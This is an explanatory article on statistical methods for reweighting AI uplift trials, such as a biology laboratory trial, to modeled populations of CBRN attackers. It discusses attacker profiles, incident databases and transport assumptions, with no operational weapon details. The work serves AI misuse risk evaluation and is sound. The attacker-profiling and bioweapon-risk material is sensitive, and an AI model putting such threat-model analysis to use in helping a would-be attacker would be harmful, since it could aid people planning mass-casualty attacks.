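# Reweighting AI uplift trial results to a modeled population of attackers

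## What an uplift trial measures and whom it measures

In an AI uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to do a set of tasks with or without an AI system, then compare the results. Uplift is how much access to the AI changes people's performance compared with what the same people would achieve with only other tools, usually the internet. Researchers have run such trials on programming, legal work and customer service. In trials about misuse, the tasks represent steps an attacker would have to carry out, such as the laboratory work involved in producing a virus.

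The volunteers in these trials are not attackers, and they probably differ from attackers in schooling, practical experience, money and motive. Statisticians in medicine and the social sciences have methods for applying a trial's result to people who weren't in it. The simplest gives more weight to participants who resemble the people of interest. Using these methods on attackers has been proposed but is not established practice. One difficulty, rare in medicine, is that the make-up of the attacker population has to come from a model, because attackers can't be counted the way a hospital counts its patients.

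A trial is trustworthy because it assigns AI access at random. Every volunteer has two possible results, one with AI and one without, and the researcher sees only one of them. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't would mix the effect of the tool with the effects of whatever led to that choice, since keen users of AI may also be more diligent or better at biology. With random assignment, even traits that nobody measured differ between the two groups (the trial's "arms") only by chance, so the arm without AI shows, on average, how the other arm would have done without it. Subtracting the success rate of the arm without AI from that of the arm with AI therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average uplift, with a margin of error that shrinks as the trial grows. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only for the people who entered the trial, because random assignment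 did not determine who volunteered.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people with minimal laboratory experience through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind AI chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to a group.

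Participants then worked alone, with safety training but no technical instruction, on five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm each came from. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the "core sequence", a model of the path from a known genetic sequence to a virus. Before the work began, the team registered completion of all three as its main outcome.

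Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. The group with AI did better in cell culture, 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, but the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (one-sided P = 0.059). That group also did better on three of the other four tasks.

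The main result is weak evidence that AI does nothing. The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks were far harder than that. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with about 6 percent succeeding, one or two lucky participants can change the comparison substantially. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they saw in the internet arm, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The team fitted that model after the fact, so it only hints at modest uplift, though it gives somewhat firmer reason to doubt a very large one.

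Uplift also depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes another trial of novices, who worked entirely on computers and had up to 13 hours with the problems. AI access raised their scores substantially, roughly fourfold on one test. Both trials recruited novices and compared AI with the internet alone, but a reader could still get very different estimates of novice uplift from them.

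Active Site recruited novices by advertising around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. Of those who joined, 81 percent were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences and closely related technical fields, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. The 5.2 and 6.6 percent figures describe these people, working in a laboratory that others had equipped and using the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

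### Volunteers in place of attackers

Active Site's sample is typical of the field. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 who had run or were running uplift studies. ("RCT" stands for randomized controlled trial.) The interviews covered 16 studies, whose samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies aimed in some way at worst-case misuse by an attacker. Researchers recruited participants mostly by convenience, through partner organisations, social media and targeted outreach.

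The practitioners reported that researchers studying malicious actors cannot recruit the population of greatest interest. Students, professionals and domain experts stand in for it, and their motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) similarly call a truly representative sample "probably impossible" and advise researchers to record each participant's demographics in as much detail as ethics review allows.

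Trial participants who stand in for attackers can differ from them in more than one way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, notes that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many relevant attackers, and that people with security clearances may know more about the subject. It adds that uplift could depend on many characteristics of the user and that nobody yet fully understands how.

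One response is to narrow the gap at recruitment. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, argue that a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift has to specify the actor population it is about. They admit participants with education between a set minimum and maximum, and give each one a fictional attacker's life history and motives to adopt during the exercise. The education limits control the volunteers' level of training, but it is much harder to check whether a student who plays an extremist for a day or two works like one.

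Another response is to leave the sample as it is and adjust the calculation afterwards. Paskov and colleagues list post-hoc analysis, including reweighting, among the remedies that practitioners suggested, but they describe it as a way to deal with imbalance between the arms or with dropout, both of which affect the comparison inside the trial. Their table of problems and remedies also links post-hoc analysis to the recruitment problem, without describing how to weight volunteers to look like attackers.

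### Carrying a result to other people

The *target population* is the group of people the conclusion is meant to be about, here a modeled population of attackers. A *covariate* is a trait, such as education or laboratory experience, that researchers record before the trial starts, so access to AI can't have changed it. A *stratum* is a group of people who share the same recorded traits. An *effect modifier* is a trait that the size of the uplift depends on.

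A trait can predict success without being an effect modifier. Suppose steady hands raise everyone's chance of success by ten percentage points, with or without AI. The ten points then cancel when one arm's rate is subtracted from the other's, so the uplift is the same even if attackers have steadier hands than students. Laboratory experience may modify the uplift, though it is not obvious in which direction. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice when an LLM is wrong, in which case trained people would gain more from it. Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, assume the reverse for programmers who check code, reasoning that an experienced reviewer would find the AI's suggestions trivial. Exploratory tests in the Active Site trial detected no effect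 modifiers, but a trial of that size could easily have missed one.

Degtiar and Rose (2021) explain in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* when a trial's average effect will differ from the target population's. If the two groups differ only in who is in them, three conditions must all hold: some kinds of people are more likely than others to enter the trial, the effect varies between people, and these two patterns are correlated. If the people most likely to volunteer gain as much from AI as everyone else, the trial's average also applies to the target population, even if the sample looks unusual.

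They also separate two situations that call for somewhat different assumptions. *Generalizing* extends a result to the population the sample came from, as when a trial of some Boston undergraduates is used to estimate the effect among all Boston undergraduates. *Transporting* extends it to a population at least partly outside the one the sample came from. Uplift trial results must be transported to inform judgments about attackers. Most of the methods deal only with differences between people and assume that setting, treatment and outcome are the same for both populations, which is a strong assumption for attackers. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

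Health researchers already transport trial results to other populations. *Estimating the Effect of a Low Nicotine Standard on Smoking Behavior* (2026) uses trials of low-nicotine cigarettes to estimate the effect among adult smokers in the United States, whose characteristics come from a large national survey. The estimated effect was smaller in that population than in the trials. Participants who smoked more at the outset had more cigarettes to give up, so the number smoked at baseline was an effect modifier. Using an earlier wave of the same survey as the target gave a different estimate, possibly because the ages differed.

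Nothing comparable seems to exist for attackers. Two searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no uplift trial with results reweighted to an attacker population. These searches did not cover news reports or company websites, and some of this work never becomes public. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were not headed for publication because of proprietary or security concerns. The searches therefore suggest, at most, that the open literature contains no such reweighting.

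The closest work found is a simulation by Frattini and colleagues, which concerns programmers. They simulated 1,000 code reviewers, enrolled about 175 of them (mostly the less experienced) in a simulated trial of AI assistance, and made the benefit of AI fall with experience. Over 50 runs, the unadjusted difference between the trial arms greatly overstated the average benefit in the full population. Two transport methods gave estimates close to the true value, although those from the reweighting method varied much more from run to run. The result is encouraging, but the case was easy because the simulation had only one effect modifier and its designers knew which one it was.

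### A constructed trial

The following invented trial illustrates the arithmetic. It has 160 participants, 80 in each arm, who each attempt one task and either succeed or fail. Before randomly assigning participants to the arms, the researchers sort them into three strata: A has never studied science, B has studied science but never worked at a laboratory bench, and C has some bench experience.

| Stratum | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Uplift |
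|---|---|---|---|
| A: no science study | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.10 |
| B: science study, no bench work | 24 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 0.15 |
| C: some bench experience | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| All participants | 31 of 80 | 44 of 80 | 0.1625 |

AI raises the success rate from 38.75 percent to 55 percent, an uplift of 16.25 percentage points. The standard error, calculated within the strata and then combined, is 7.6 points, which gives a 95 percent interval from roughly 1 to 31 points. By the standards of the field, this would be a positive but imprecise result.

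The 0.1625 is an average of the three stratum uplifts, and the weights in that average are the strata's shares of the sample, 12.5, 75 and 12.5 percent:

0.125 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.125 × 0.30 = 0.1625

Those shares reflect who answered the advertisement. Now suppose that an analyst believes most attackers of concern have worked in a laboratory, and assigns 10 percent of them to stratum A, 30 percent to B and 60 percent to C. Call this invented set of shares the trained mix. With the same stratum uplifts, the average becomes:

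0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.235

Reweighting raises the uplift from 16 points to more than 23 without changing any participant's result. The increase of 0.0725 is the sum of the change in each stratum's share multiplied by that stratum's uplift: −0.0025 from A, −0.0675 from B and +0.1425 from C. If the three uplifts were equal, these terms would sum to zero and any mix would give the trial's own figure. Stewart, Brantner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight a Minute* that in clinical studies generally, the data chosen to represent the target population determine which effect the analyst is estimating.

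The new figure of 0.235 depends heavily on stratum C, which contributes 0.18 of it but has only ten participants in each arm. If one of the stratum's eight successes with AI had been a failure, the trial's overall uplift would have fallen from 0.1625 to 0.15, and the figure for the trained mix from 0.235 to 0.175.

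## Specifying the attackers to whom the result should apply

The trained mix in the constructed trial was an analyst's guess. In a real analysis, the analyst needs grounds for the shares and should write down both before calculating any weight. Otherwise it is too easy to try several attacker mixes (sets of assumed shares of attackers with each profile, or combination of traits) and keep the one that gives the most welcome answer. Researchers in medicine and economics guard against this by registering an analysis plan before they have results. Zhang wants AI developers to do the same for the attackers they have in mind (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

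Few developers currently describe attackers precisely enough for reweighting. Of the twelve developers whose safety policies Zhang read, Magic describes one attacker fairly fully, as someone at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms, so an analyst can't work out what share of volunteers resembles them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe the attackers at all.

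### Who counts as an attacker

"Attackers" could mean everyone who intends an attack, only those who attempt one, or only those who reach the stage that the trial models. For a trial like Active Site's, the last group is people who already have a working laboratory and the necessary materials. The three groups differ in makeup because some kinds of people are more likely than others to give up or fail along the way.

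Suppose that 60 percent of people with intent belong to stratum A (no science study), 30 percent to B (science study but no bench work) and 10 percent to C (some bench experience). Call this invented set of shares the novice mix. Suppose also that 5 percent of the people in A go on to attempt an attack, 10 percent of those in B and 30 percent of those in C. Multiplying each share by the chance of an attempt gives:

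A: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03

B: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

C: 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

The three products are equal, so each stratum makes up a third of the people who attempt an attack, even though A has six times as many people with intent as C. A stratum's share of those who attempt is its share of those with intent times its members' chance of attempting, divided by the sum of these products across all strata. The same rule gives the shares at any later stage.

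Historical records show shifts of this kind. Gupta and colleagues took counts from the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, which START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiled from public sources. They found 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 214 of which led to use. The figures were 89 and 23 for biological plots, and 42 and 3 for radiological plots. Biological cases therefore make up 17 percent of the plots in these three counts but less than 10 percent of the uses.

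The people involved change too. The successor to POICN, described in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025), covers 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Right-wing extremists and anti-abortion extremists each account for 22 events, but all 22 anti-abortion events were attacks, compared with only two of the right-wing events.

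AI access complicates the choice because it may change who attempts an attack. If it doubled the chance of an attempt in stratum A from 5 to 10 percent and did not change it in the others, A's share of those who attempt would rise from a third to a half. Plotters do switch methods, which is some reason to expect such a shift. Binder reports that 12 of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned led to a later plot with conventional weapons. A tool that made an unconventional method look easier could plausibly keep some of those people from switching.

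An uplift trial can't measure how AI changes the number of attempted attacks, because the researchers give everybody the task. In stratum A of the constructed trial, AI raises the success rate from 20 to 30 percent. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, successes would triple rather than rise by half. The analyst therefore has to say whether the target is the people who would attempt an attack anyway or everyone who would attempt one once AI is available. The trial's comparison suits the first group, since they would do the task with or without AI. The second group includes people who would not have tried without AI, so for them the internet-only arm describes attempts they would never have made. It seems cleaner to define the target as those who would try anyway and to treat any extra attempts as a separate question.

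### Describing an attacker

After deciding which attackers to include, the analyst chooses which traits to describe them by. Zhang proposes six attributes, drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and divides each into four or five tiers. The taxonomy is a master's project and is not part of any standard, but it is more specific than anything in the developers' policies. The last column of the table, which is not part of the taxonomy, lists where researchers running a trial would find information on each attribute.

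| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Where it sits in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Prompts an existing chatbot | Advances the methods of the field | The volunteer |
| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | The volunteer |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | The team, if there is one |
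| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, lasting facilities | The laboratory or computers provided |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The budget allowed |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | The schedule |

Researchers can record each volunteer's skill with AI and prior knowledge before the trial starts. A questionnaire about degrees will probably not be enough to measure prior knowledge, because Zhang separates people who can follow a protocol from those who can carry out the work and fix it when it goes wrong. Two biology graduates could easily fall into different groups, so a short practical test would help.

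The other four attributes mostly describe a group or a setting. A volunteer who works alone has no organization to measure, though a trial that assigned whole teams could record their size and structure. Volunteers' savings hardly matter if the researchers buy the equipment. Gupta and colleagues told participants in three of their four domains to plan as a lone attacker with $7,500, which put all of them in the second of Zhang's five financial tiers regardless of their own savings. Weighting only changes how much each participant counts, so it can't show how attackers with a million dollars would perform if everyone in the trial had a $7,500 budget.

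Volunteers surely differ in how long they keep working, but researchers can't use persistence during the trial as a covariate, because AI access might affect how soon someone gives up. A measure taken before the trial, such as a record of finishing long projects, would avoid this problem, though it would be a rougher guide to persistence.

Zhang stresses that the combination of tiers matters more than any single tier, and gives the example of a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology. The researcher works alone in a shared university laboratory, has spent several months on the plan, and has less than $1,000 and little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. Calling this person "moderately capable" would hide that they need little help with the science and perhaps a good deal with planning. Zhang suggests that a trial about such a person should recruit people with doctoral training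 rather than second-year undergraduates.

Five attributes with five tiers each and one with four give 12,500 possible profiles. A trial with 160 participants can't cover them all, so the analyst has to merge tiers and leave attributes out. Strata A, B and C are an extreme case, as they reduce the whole taxonomy to three coarse levels of prior knowledge.

### Finding the shares

Zhang's taxonomy provides attacker profiles but not the share of attackers in each. Records of past incidents are an obvious place to look for those shares. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021) explains that most earlier research on CBRN terrorism relied on theorizing or a few famous cases, partly because there was no comprehensive database to analyze.

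START now also has a database of 541 individual perpetrators who used or tried to use CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024, for ideological or criminal reasons. According to Binder, five had less than a high-school education, 38 had a high-school education, 51 had some undergraduate education and 54 had some postgraduate education. The education of the remaining 393 is unknown.

Of the 148 people whose education is on record, 105 (71 percent) had studied at university. Education is unknown for the other 393 people on the list. The share of the full list with some university study could therefore be anywhere from 19 percent, if none of those 393 had studied at university, to 92 percent, if all of them had. The 71 percent figure holds for the full list only if the people without education records resemble the other 148.

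The 71 percent figure may well be too high, because newspapers are more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than the lack of one. University study is also a poor measure of relevant skill. Binder concludes that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience. Of the twelve individuals in the database who each carried out a plot that killed five or more people, only one had a known advanced education.

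The list omits anyone the authorities never identified, and people who quietly drop a plan rarely leave any trace. Suppose half of all attackers are trained, and investigators identify 80 percent of the untrained ones but only 40 percent of the trained ones. Two thirds of the people on the list would then be untrained. This bias makes attackers look less skilled than they are, whereas the newspapers' interest in doctorates makes them look better educated, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Thirty-five percent of the listed people operated in the United States, which Binder attributes mainly to the openness of its courts.

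Even when a trait is well recorded, the share of people who have it can depend on whom the database includes. Lone actors make up 34 percent of the listed individuals but were responsible for 14 percent of the events in START's event database. The difference comes largely from criminals, most of whom acted alone and few of whom appear in the event database. Without the criminals, lone actors make up about 13 percent of the individuals.

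Studies of extremists in general offer larger samples, but most of the people in them never sought such weapons. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, found that engineers were three to four times as common among violent Islamists with degrees as would be expected from the share of engineering students in Islamic countries. They compiled their list of 404 members of violent groups from many sources, and admit that it does not fully represent a population of unknown size.

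The engineering finding does not apply to all attackers. Gambetta and Hertog's earlier paper, *Engineers of Jihad*, reports that engineers are virtually absent from violent left-wing groups. It also reports that science, engineering and medical graduates as a whole are over-represented in Islamist movements in the Muslim world but not in the newer Western groups. A large share of engineers also does not show that the groups wanted technical skill. The research found no evidence for that explanation, according to the trade magazine *Professional Engineering*.

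Guarrieri and Meisel compared extremists who pursued chemical or biological agents with other extremists, and found no evidence that education affected the choice. Extremists who were students or had no job were more likely to pursue these agents than those with jobs. If education makes no difference, an analyst could estimate the share of attackers at each education level from the much larger records on other extremists. But the sample was small, so the study may have missed a real difference, and it examined who pursues an agent, not who succeeds in making one.

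When records are lacking, analysts can use structured expert judgement. An organizer separately asks several specialists to estimate the share of attackers in each group, with a range around each estimate, then combines the answers by a rule chosen beforehand. Some organizers first ask questions with known answers and give more weight to the specialists who answer them well. This works best when someone eventually learns the true values, but nobody will ever count the attackers. Specialists who have all studied the same few cases may also agree and still be wrong.

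The remaining option is to choose hypothetical mixes, label them as such, and calculate the result under each. The novice mix and the trained mix (10, 30 and 60 percent in strata A, B and C) are two such scenarios. Neither is an estimate, and each describes attackers only by their prior knowledge. In the constructed trial, uplift is 0.135 under the novice mix and 0.235 under the trained mix. Breiger (2016), writing about the reliability of CBRN data, supports the rule that analysts must tell policymakers when different assumptions for filling gaps lead to different conclusions. Scenario mixes make this easy because the assumption is explicit.

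### Shares of combinations

Sources on attackers usually describe one trait at a time. To estimate attackers' budgets, Zhang relies mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than about $50,000. Zhang estimates planning time from a different study, of terrorism in the United States. Even if both studies were accurate for the attackers of concern, they would not show how many of those attackers have little money and plenty of time.

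Suppose 40 percent of attackers are trained and 30 percent are funded. These are *marginal* shares, each describing a single trait. The *joint* share, of attackers who are both trained and funded, could be anywhere from zero, if no funded attacker is trained, to 30 percent, if every funded attacker is. It is 12 percent (0.40 × 0.30) only if the traits are independent, meaning that funded attackers are as likely to be trained as unfunded ones. That seems unlikely, since a group with money can hire or recruit people with skills.

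The share of attackers who are both trained and funded affects the average uplift only if the effect of training on uplift depends on funding. Suppose AI adds 40 percentage points for attackers who are both trained and funded and 10 points for everyone else. The average uplift is then 10 points if the joint share is zero, 13.6 points if it is 12 percent, as independence implies here, and 19 points if it is 30 percent. If training and funding instead each add a fixed amount to the uplift, the marginal shares are enough to calculate the average. An analyst who has only marginal shares should say which of these situations they are assuming.

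Raking is a common way to build a joint table from marginal shares. The analyst starts with a table that shows how the traits go together somewhere, perhaps in a set of well-documented cases. They multiply the entries in each row so that the rows add up to the desired totals, then do the same for the columns. Fixing the columns upsets the rows slightly, so they repeat both steps until everything fits. Here is an example with invented starting figures, in percent:

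| | Start | After matching training | After matching funding | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and funded | 30 | 24 | 20 | 20.8 |
| Trained, not funded | 20 | 16 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Funded, not trained | 10 | 12 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Neither | 40 | 48 | 52.5 | 50.8 |

In the final column, 40 percent are trained and 30 percent are funded, as intended. The share who are both is 20.8 percent, above the 12 percent that independence would give, because trained people were more likely to be funded in the starting table. Raking preserves that association exactly, so the odds of being funded are still six times as high for trained people as for untrained people. If all four entries had started at 25, the share who are both would have been 12 percent.

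Raking adjusts a table to match the specified totals for each trait, but the information about how traits combine has to come from the starting table. An analyst who starts with the trial volunteers assumes that training and money go together among attackers as they do among the students and professionals who answered an advertisement.

### Novices or experts

People who work on biological risk disagree about whether uplift trials should test novices or experts. Gupta and colleagues favor testing people with a little training. They argue that someone with no scientific background could not act on a model's guidance and would face so many other obstacles that the added risk is minimal, whereas people with medium or high skill can already plan or carry out an attack. Most safety policies are about whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, so Gupta and colleagues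 think testing experts answers the wrong question.

For biology, their rule admits people who have completed at least one relevant college course but have no degree in the field. This group roughly matches stratum B, so it fits neither the novice mix nor the trained mix. They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured uplift by confusing existing ability with the effect of AI. This seems wrong for a randomized trial, because randomization balances existing ability between the arms. Their argument about which question to ask is stronger.

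Another argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a thousand is an expert and intent is equally common in both groups, 99.9 percent of the people with intent are novices.

Those who favor focusing on experts reply that the size of a group is not all that matters. Experts can ask better questions and notice a model's mistakes, so they are likely to benefit from a new capability before novices do. A developer that waits for uplift to appear in novices might recognize the danger too late. They also point out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that pursued chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training, and that American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefense scientist. On this view, the main concern is someone who already has some expertise and is stuck on a particular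 step.

Much of the disagreement comes from using different definitions of an attacker. A headcount makes sense for everyone with intent, but the historical cases are about people who got far. The same population can produce both invented mixes. If people with intent follow the novice mix, and those in strata B and C are six and 36 times as likely as those in stratum A to reach the modeled stage, then the people who reach it will follow the trained mix. START's records loosely fit this pattern. Binder finds little relevant skill among attackers in general, but reports that the rare sophisticated efforts with biological agents were limited to crimes involving insiders.

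There is still disagreement about how much more likely experts are to succeed, and the incident records are too sparse to settle it. A trial can at least match its target population to the decision it is meant to inform. Among the policies Zhang compares, OpenAI's refers both to "novice" actors with a basic technical background and to experts. Anthropic's refers to people with basic technical backgrounds and, for novel weapons, to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A developer with thresholds for both kinds of attacker needs a separate estimate for each, because a single average could be low even if the uplift for experts were large.

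## The assumptions that let a volunteer effect stand for an attacker effect

Weighting the constructed trial by the trained mix gave an uplift of 0.235. Attackers with that mix would gain that much from AI only if five assumptions hold. Medical researchers rely on the same five when they apply trial results to other populations, but some are much harder to defend for attackers than for patients.

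### The transport formula

Each person has two possible results on the task, Y₁ with AI and Y₀ without it, each equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. These are results under the trial's conditions, meaning its AI models, laboratory and schedule. Y₁* and Y₀* are the same person's results under the conditions attackers face. E stands for an average, the vertical bar means "among", and x is a profile, such as stratum A. The analyst wants the average of Y₁* − Y₀* among attackers.

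The derivation starts by replacing the attackers' conditions with the trial's:

(1) E(Y₁* − Y₀* | attackers) = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | attackers)

For a volunteer effect to stand for an attacker effect, the treatment (AI access and the alternative to it) and the outcome (what counts as success at which task) must be the same in the trial and in the modeled attacker population. There must also be no *interference*, meaning that one person's result must not depend on who else has AI.

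Next, the analyst sorts the attackers by profile and averages over the profiles. This is arithmetic and assumes nothing:

(2) E(Y₁ − Y₀ | attackers) = sum over x of E(Y₁ − Y₀ | x, attackers) × attackers' share of x

The trial contains no attackers, so volunteers with the same profile have to take their place:

(3) E(Y₁ − Y₀ | x, attackers) = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | x, volunteers)

This line assumes that volunteers and attackers with the same recorded traits have the same average uplift. It also requires *positivity*, meaning that every profile found among the attackers also occurs among the volunteers. Otherwise, the right-hand side has no volunteers with that profile to average over.

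Each volunteer shows only one of the two results, so the last line depends on random assignment:

(4) E(Y₁ − Y₀ | x, volunteers) = success rate at x with AI − success rate at x without AI

It also requires that volunteers with AI did not help those without it. Putting the four lines together gives the transport formula:

attackers' uplift = sum over x of (trial's uplift at x) × (attackers' share of x)

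Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) point out in *External Validity* that demographers have used this kind of reweighting for a century. It is harder to explain why the effect at a given profile should be the same in two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

### When attackers have a different AI, task or setting

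Most uplift trials look weakest on line 1. Active Site's volunteers used mid-2025 models with the safety classifiers off. An attacker who uses a public chatbot may run into those classifiers and gain less than the volunteers did, while one with a newer model may gain more. The treatment also changed during the trial, because participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out in August.

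The condition can be relaxed a little. Degtiar and Rose note that a treatment can have several versions if they occur in the same proportions in both populations. But it is hard to see how anyone could show that attackers divide their time between models in the same proportions as the volunteers did.

The arm without AI also has to match the help an attacker would have without AI, since uplift is the difference between the two arms. Hong and colleagues blocked email, messaging and AI summaries in search engines for the internet arm, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. A real attacker without a chatbot could still ask a friend or post a question. If that help replaces some of what AI would have provided, the attacker's uplift is smaller than the trial's.

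An attacker might also have many months, while the trial's 39 sessions added up to at most 156 hours and participants were not allowed to study the tasks at home. In cell culture, the arm with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. The trial can't show whether, given more time, people without AI would catch up or people with AI would finish harder tasks that no one completed in the trial.

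The task was also narrower than an attack. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the DNA work and treated the steps as separate tasks. After the trial, but before they knew which results came from which arm, they lowered the amount of harmless virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original requirement, for practical reasons. An attacker's task has its own threshold, and uplift at that threshold may differ from uplift at the one used in the trial.

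Taking part in a trial can itself affect people. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) states an assumption that the usual notation leaves implicit, that being invited to a trial and taking part in it affect people only through the treatment they are assigned. Active Site paid its volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and gave them all a course in using LLMs. An attacker who never had such a course might get less out of the same model.

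Reweighting can't fix any of this. A weighted average always lies within the range of the numbers it averages. The stratum uplifts in the constructed trial run from 0.10 to 0.30, so every attacker mix gives an estimate in that range. If a newer model had an uplift of 0.40 in every stratum, no weighting of the trial's results would produce 0.40.

Suppose instead that safeguards halved the uplift in every stratum, so the correct estimate for the trained mix was 0.1175. An analyst could get the same number by reweighting the old results to 65 percent of attackers in stratum A and 35 percent in B, but those weights would misdescribe the attackers. Adjusting for a different model or safeguard requires evidence about that model or safeguard, such as a second trial.

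Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) say in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* that researchers should explicitly examine differences in treatment between settings, but they assume there are none because their paper is about something else. That assumption is usually reasonable for a pill, but for AI access such differences could easily be the largest source of error.

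### Attackers who work together

The no-interference assumption is plausible inside a well-run trial. Active Site kept the two arms in separate rooms and had everyone work alone. But attackers often work in groups. If one member has AI and passes on the answers, the others' results depend on that member's access, and a person's uplift is no longer well defined.

Treating the group as the unit can change the estimated effect of AI a great deal. An example is a team of three people from the same stratum of the constructed trial, who either all have AI or all lack it. They try independently, and the team succeeds if any member does. In stratum A, the team's chance of success is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 without AI and 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 with it.

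| Stratum | Uplift for one person | Uplift for a team of three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.169 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.117 |

Stratum C gains the most when people work alone but the least when they work in teams, because a team of three people with bench experience already succeeds seven times in eight without AI. The trained mix now gives 0.125 and the novice mix 0.151, which reverses their order. Real teams divide up the work and correct each other's mistakes, so these figures illustrate the problem and aren't predictions.

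The natural remedy is to assign whole teams at random and transport the effect on teams. *Extending inferences from a cluster randomized trial to a target population* (2022) gives the conditions for trials that randomize groups, which have the same form as those for individuals. The profiles would then describe teams, so the analyst would need to know how common each kind of team is among attackers.

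### Equal uplift, and somebody to measure it in

Line 3 allows individuals to differ and requires only that attackers and volunteers with the same profile gain the same amount on average. A stronger version requires the results themselves, not just the gains, to match given the traits. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) calls this stronger version "often a strong and untestable assumption" in the context of medical trials.

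Attackers intend to do harm and volunteers don't, and no analyst can adjust for that difference. Degtiar and Rose explain that the covariates can't include a trait that completely separates the two populations, such as hospital type when researchers transport results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Intent is such a trait, so the analyst has to assume that it doesn't affect uplift among people with the same recorded traits. But it might well affect uplift. An attacker who fears that the AI company keeps records may ask vague questions and get vague answers, while one with a strong motive may keep asking long after a paid student would have stopped.

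Nguyen and colleagues add that researchers must measure the traits in the same way and without error in both populations. Active Site used a 30-point survey of biology experience, on which 84 percent of participants scored ten or less. Nobody has survey scores for attackers, so an analyst who puts a suspect in stratum B because he reportedly once took some chemistry courses is guessing how he would have answered the survey.

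Positivity can fail by design. Active Site admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, and a trial with that rule can't estimate the uplift of experienced attackers, however many people it enrolls. A small trial may also enroll no one from a stratum by chance. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) describes positivity as a condition on what would happen as the trial grew without limit, so an empty stratum among 160 people does not prove that positivity fails, though the analyst still has no result for that stratum.

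### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim represent these assumptions in a *selection diagram*. The analyst draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and adds a square pointing to every variable that might arise differently in the two populations. An analyst who leaves out a square assumes that the process behind that variable is the same in both.

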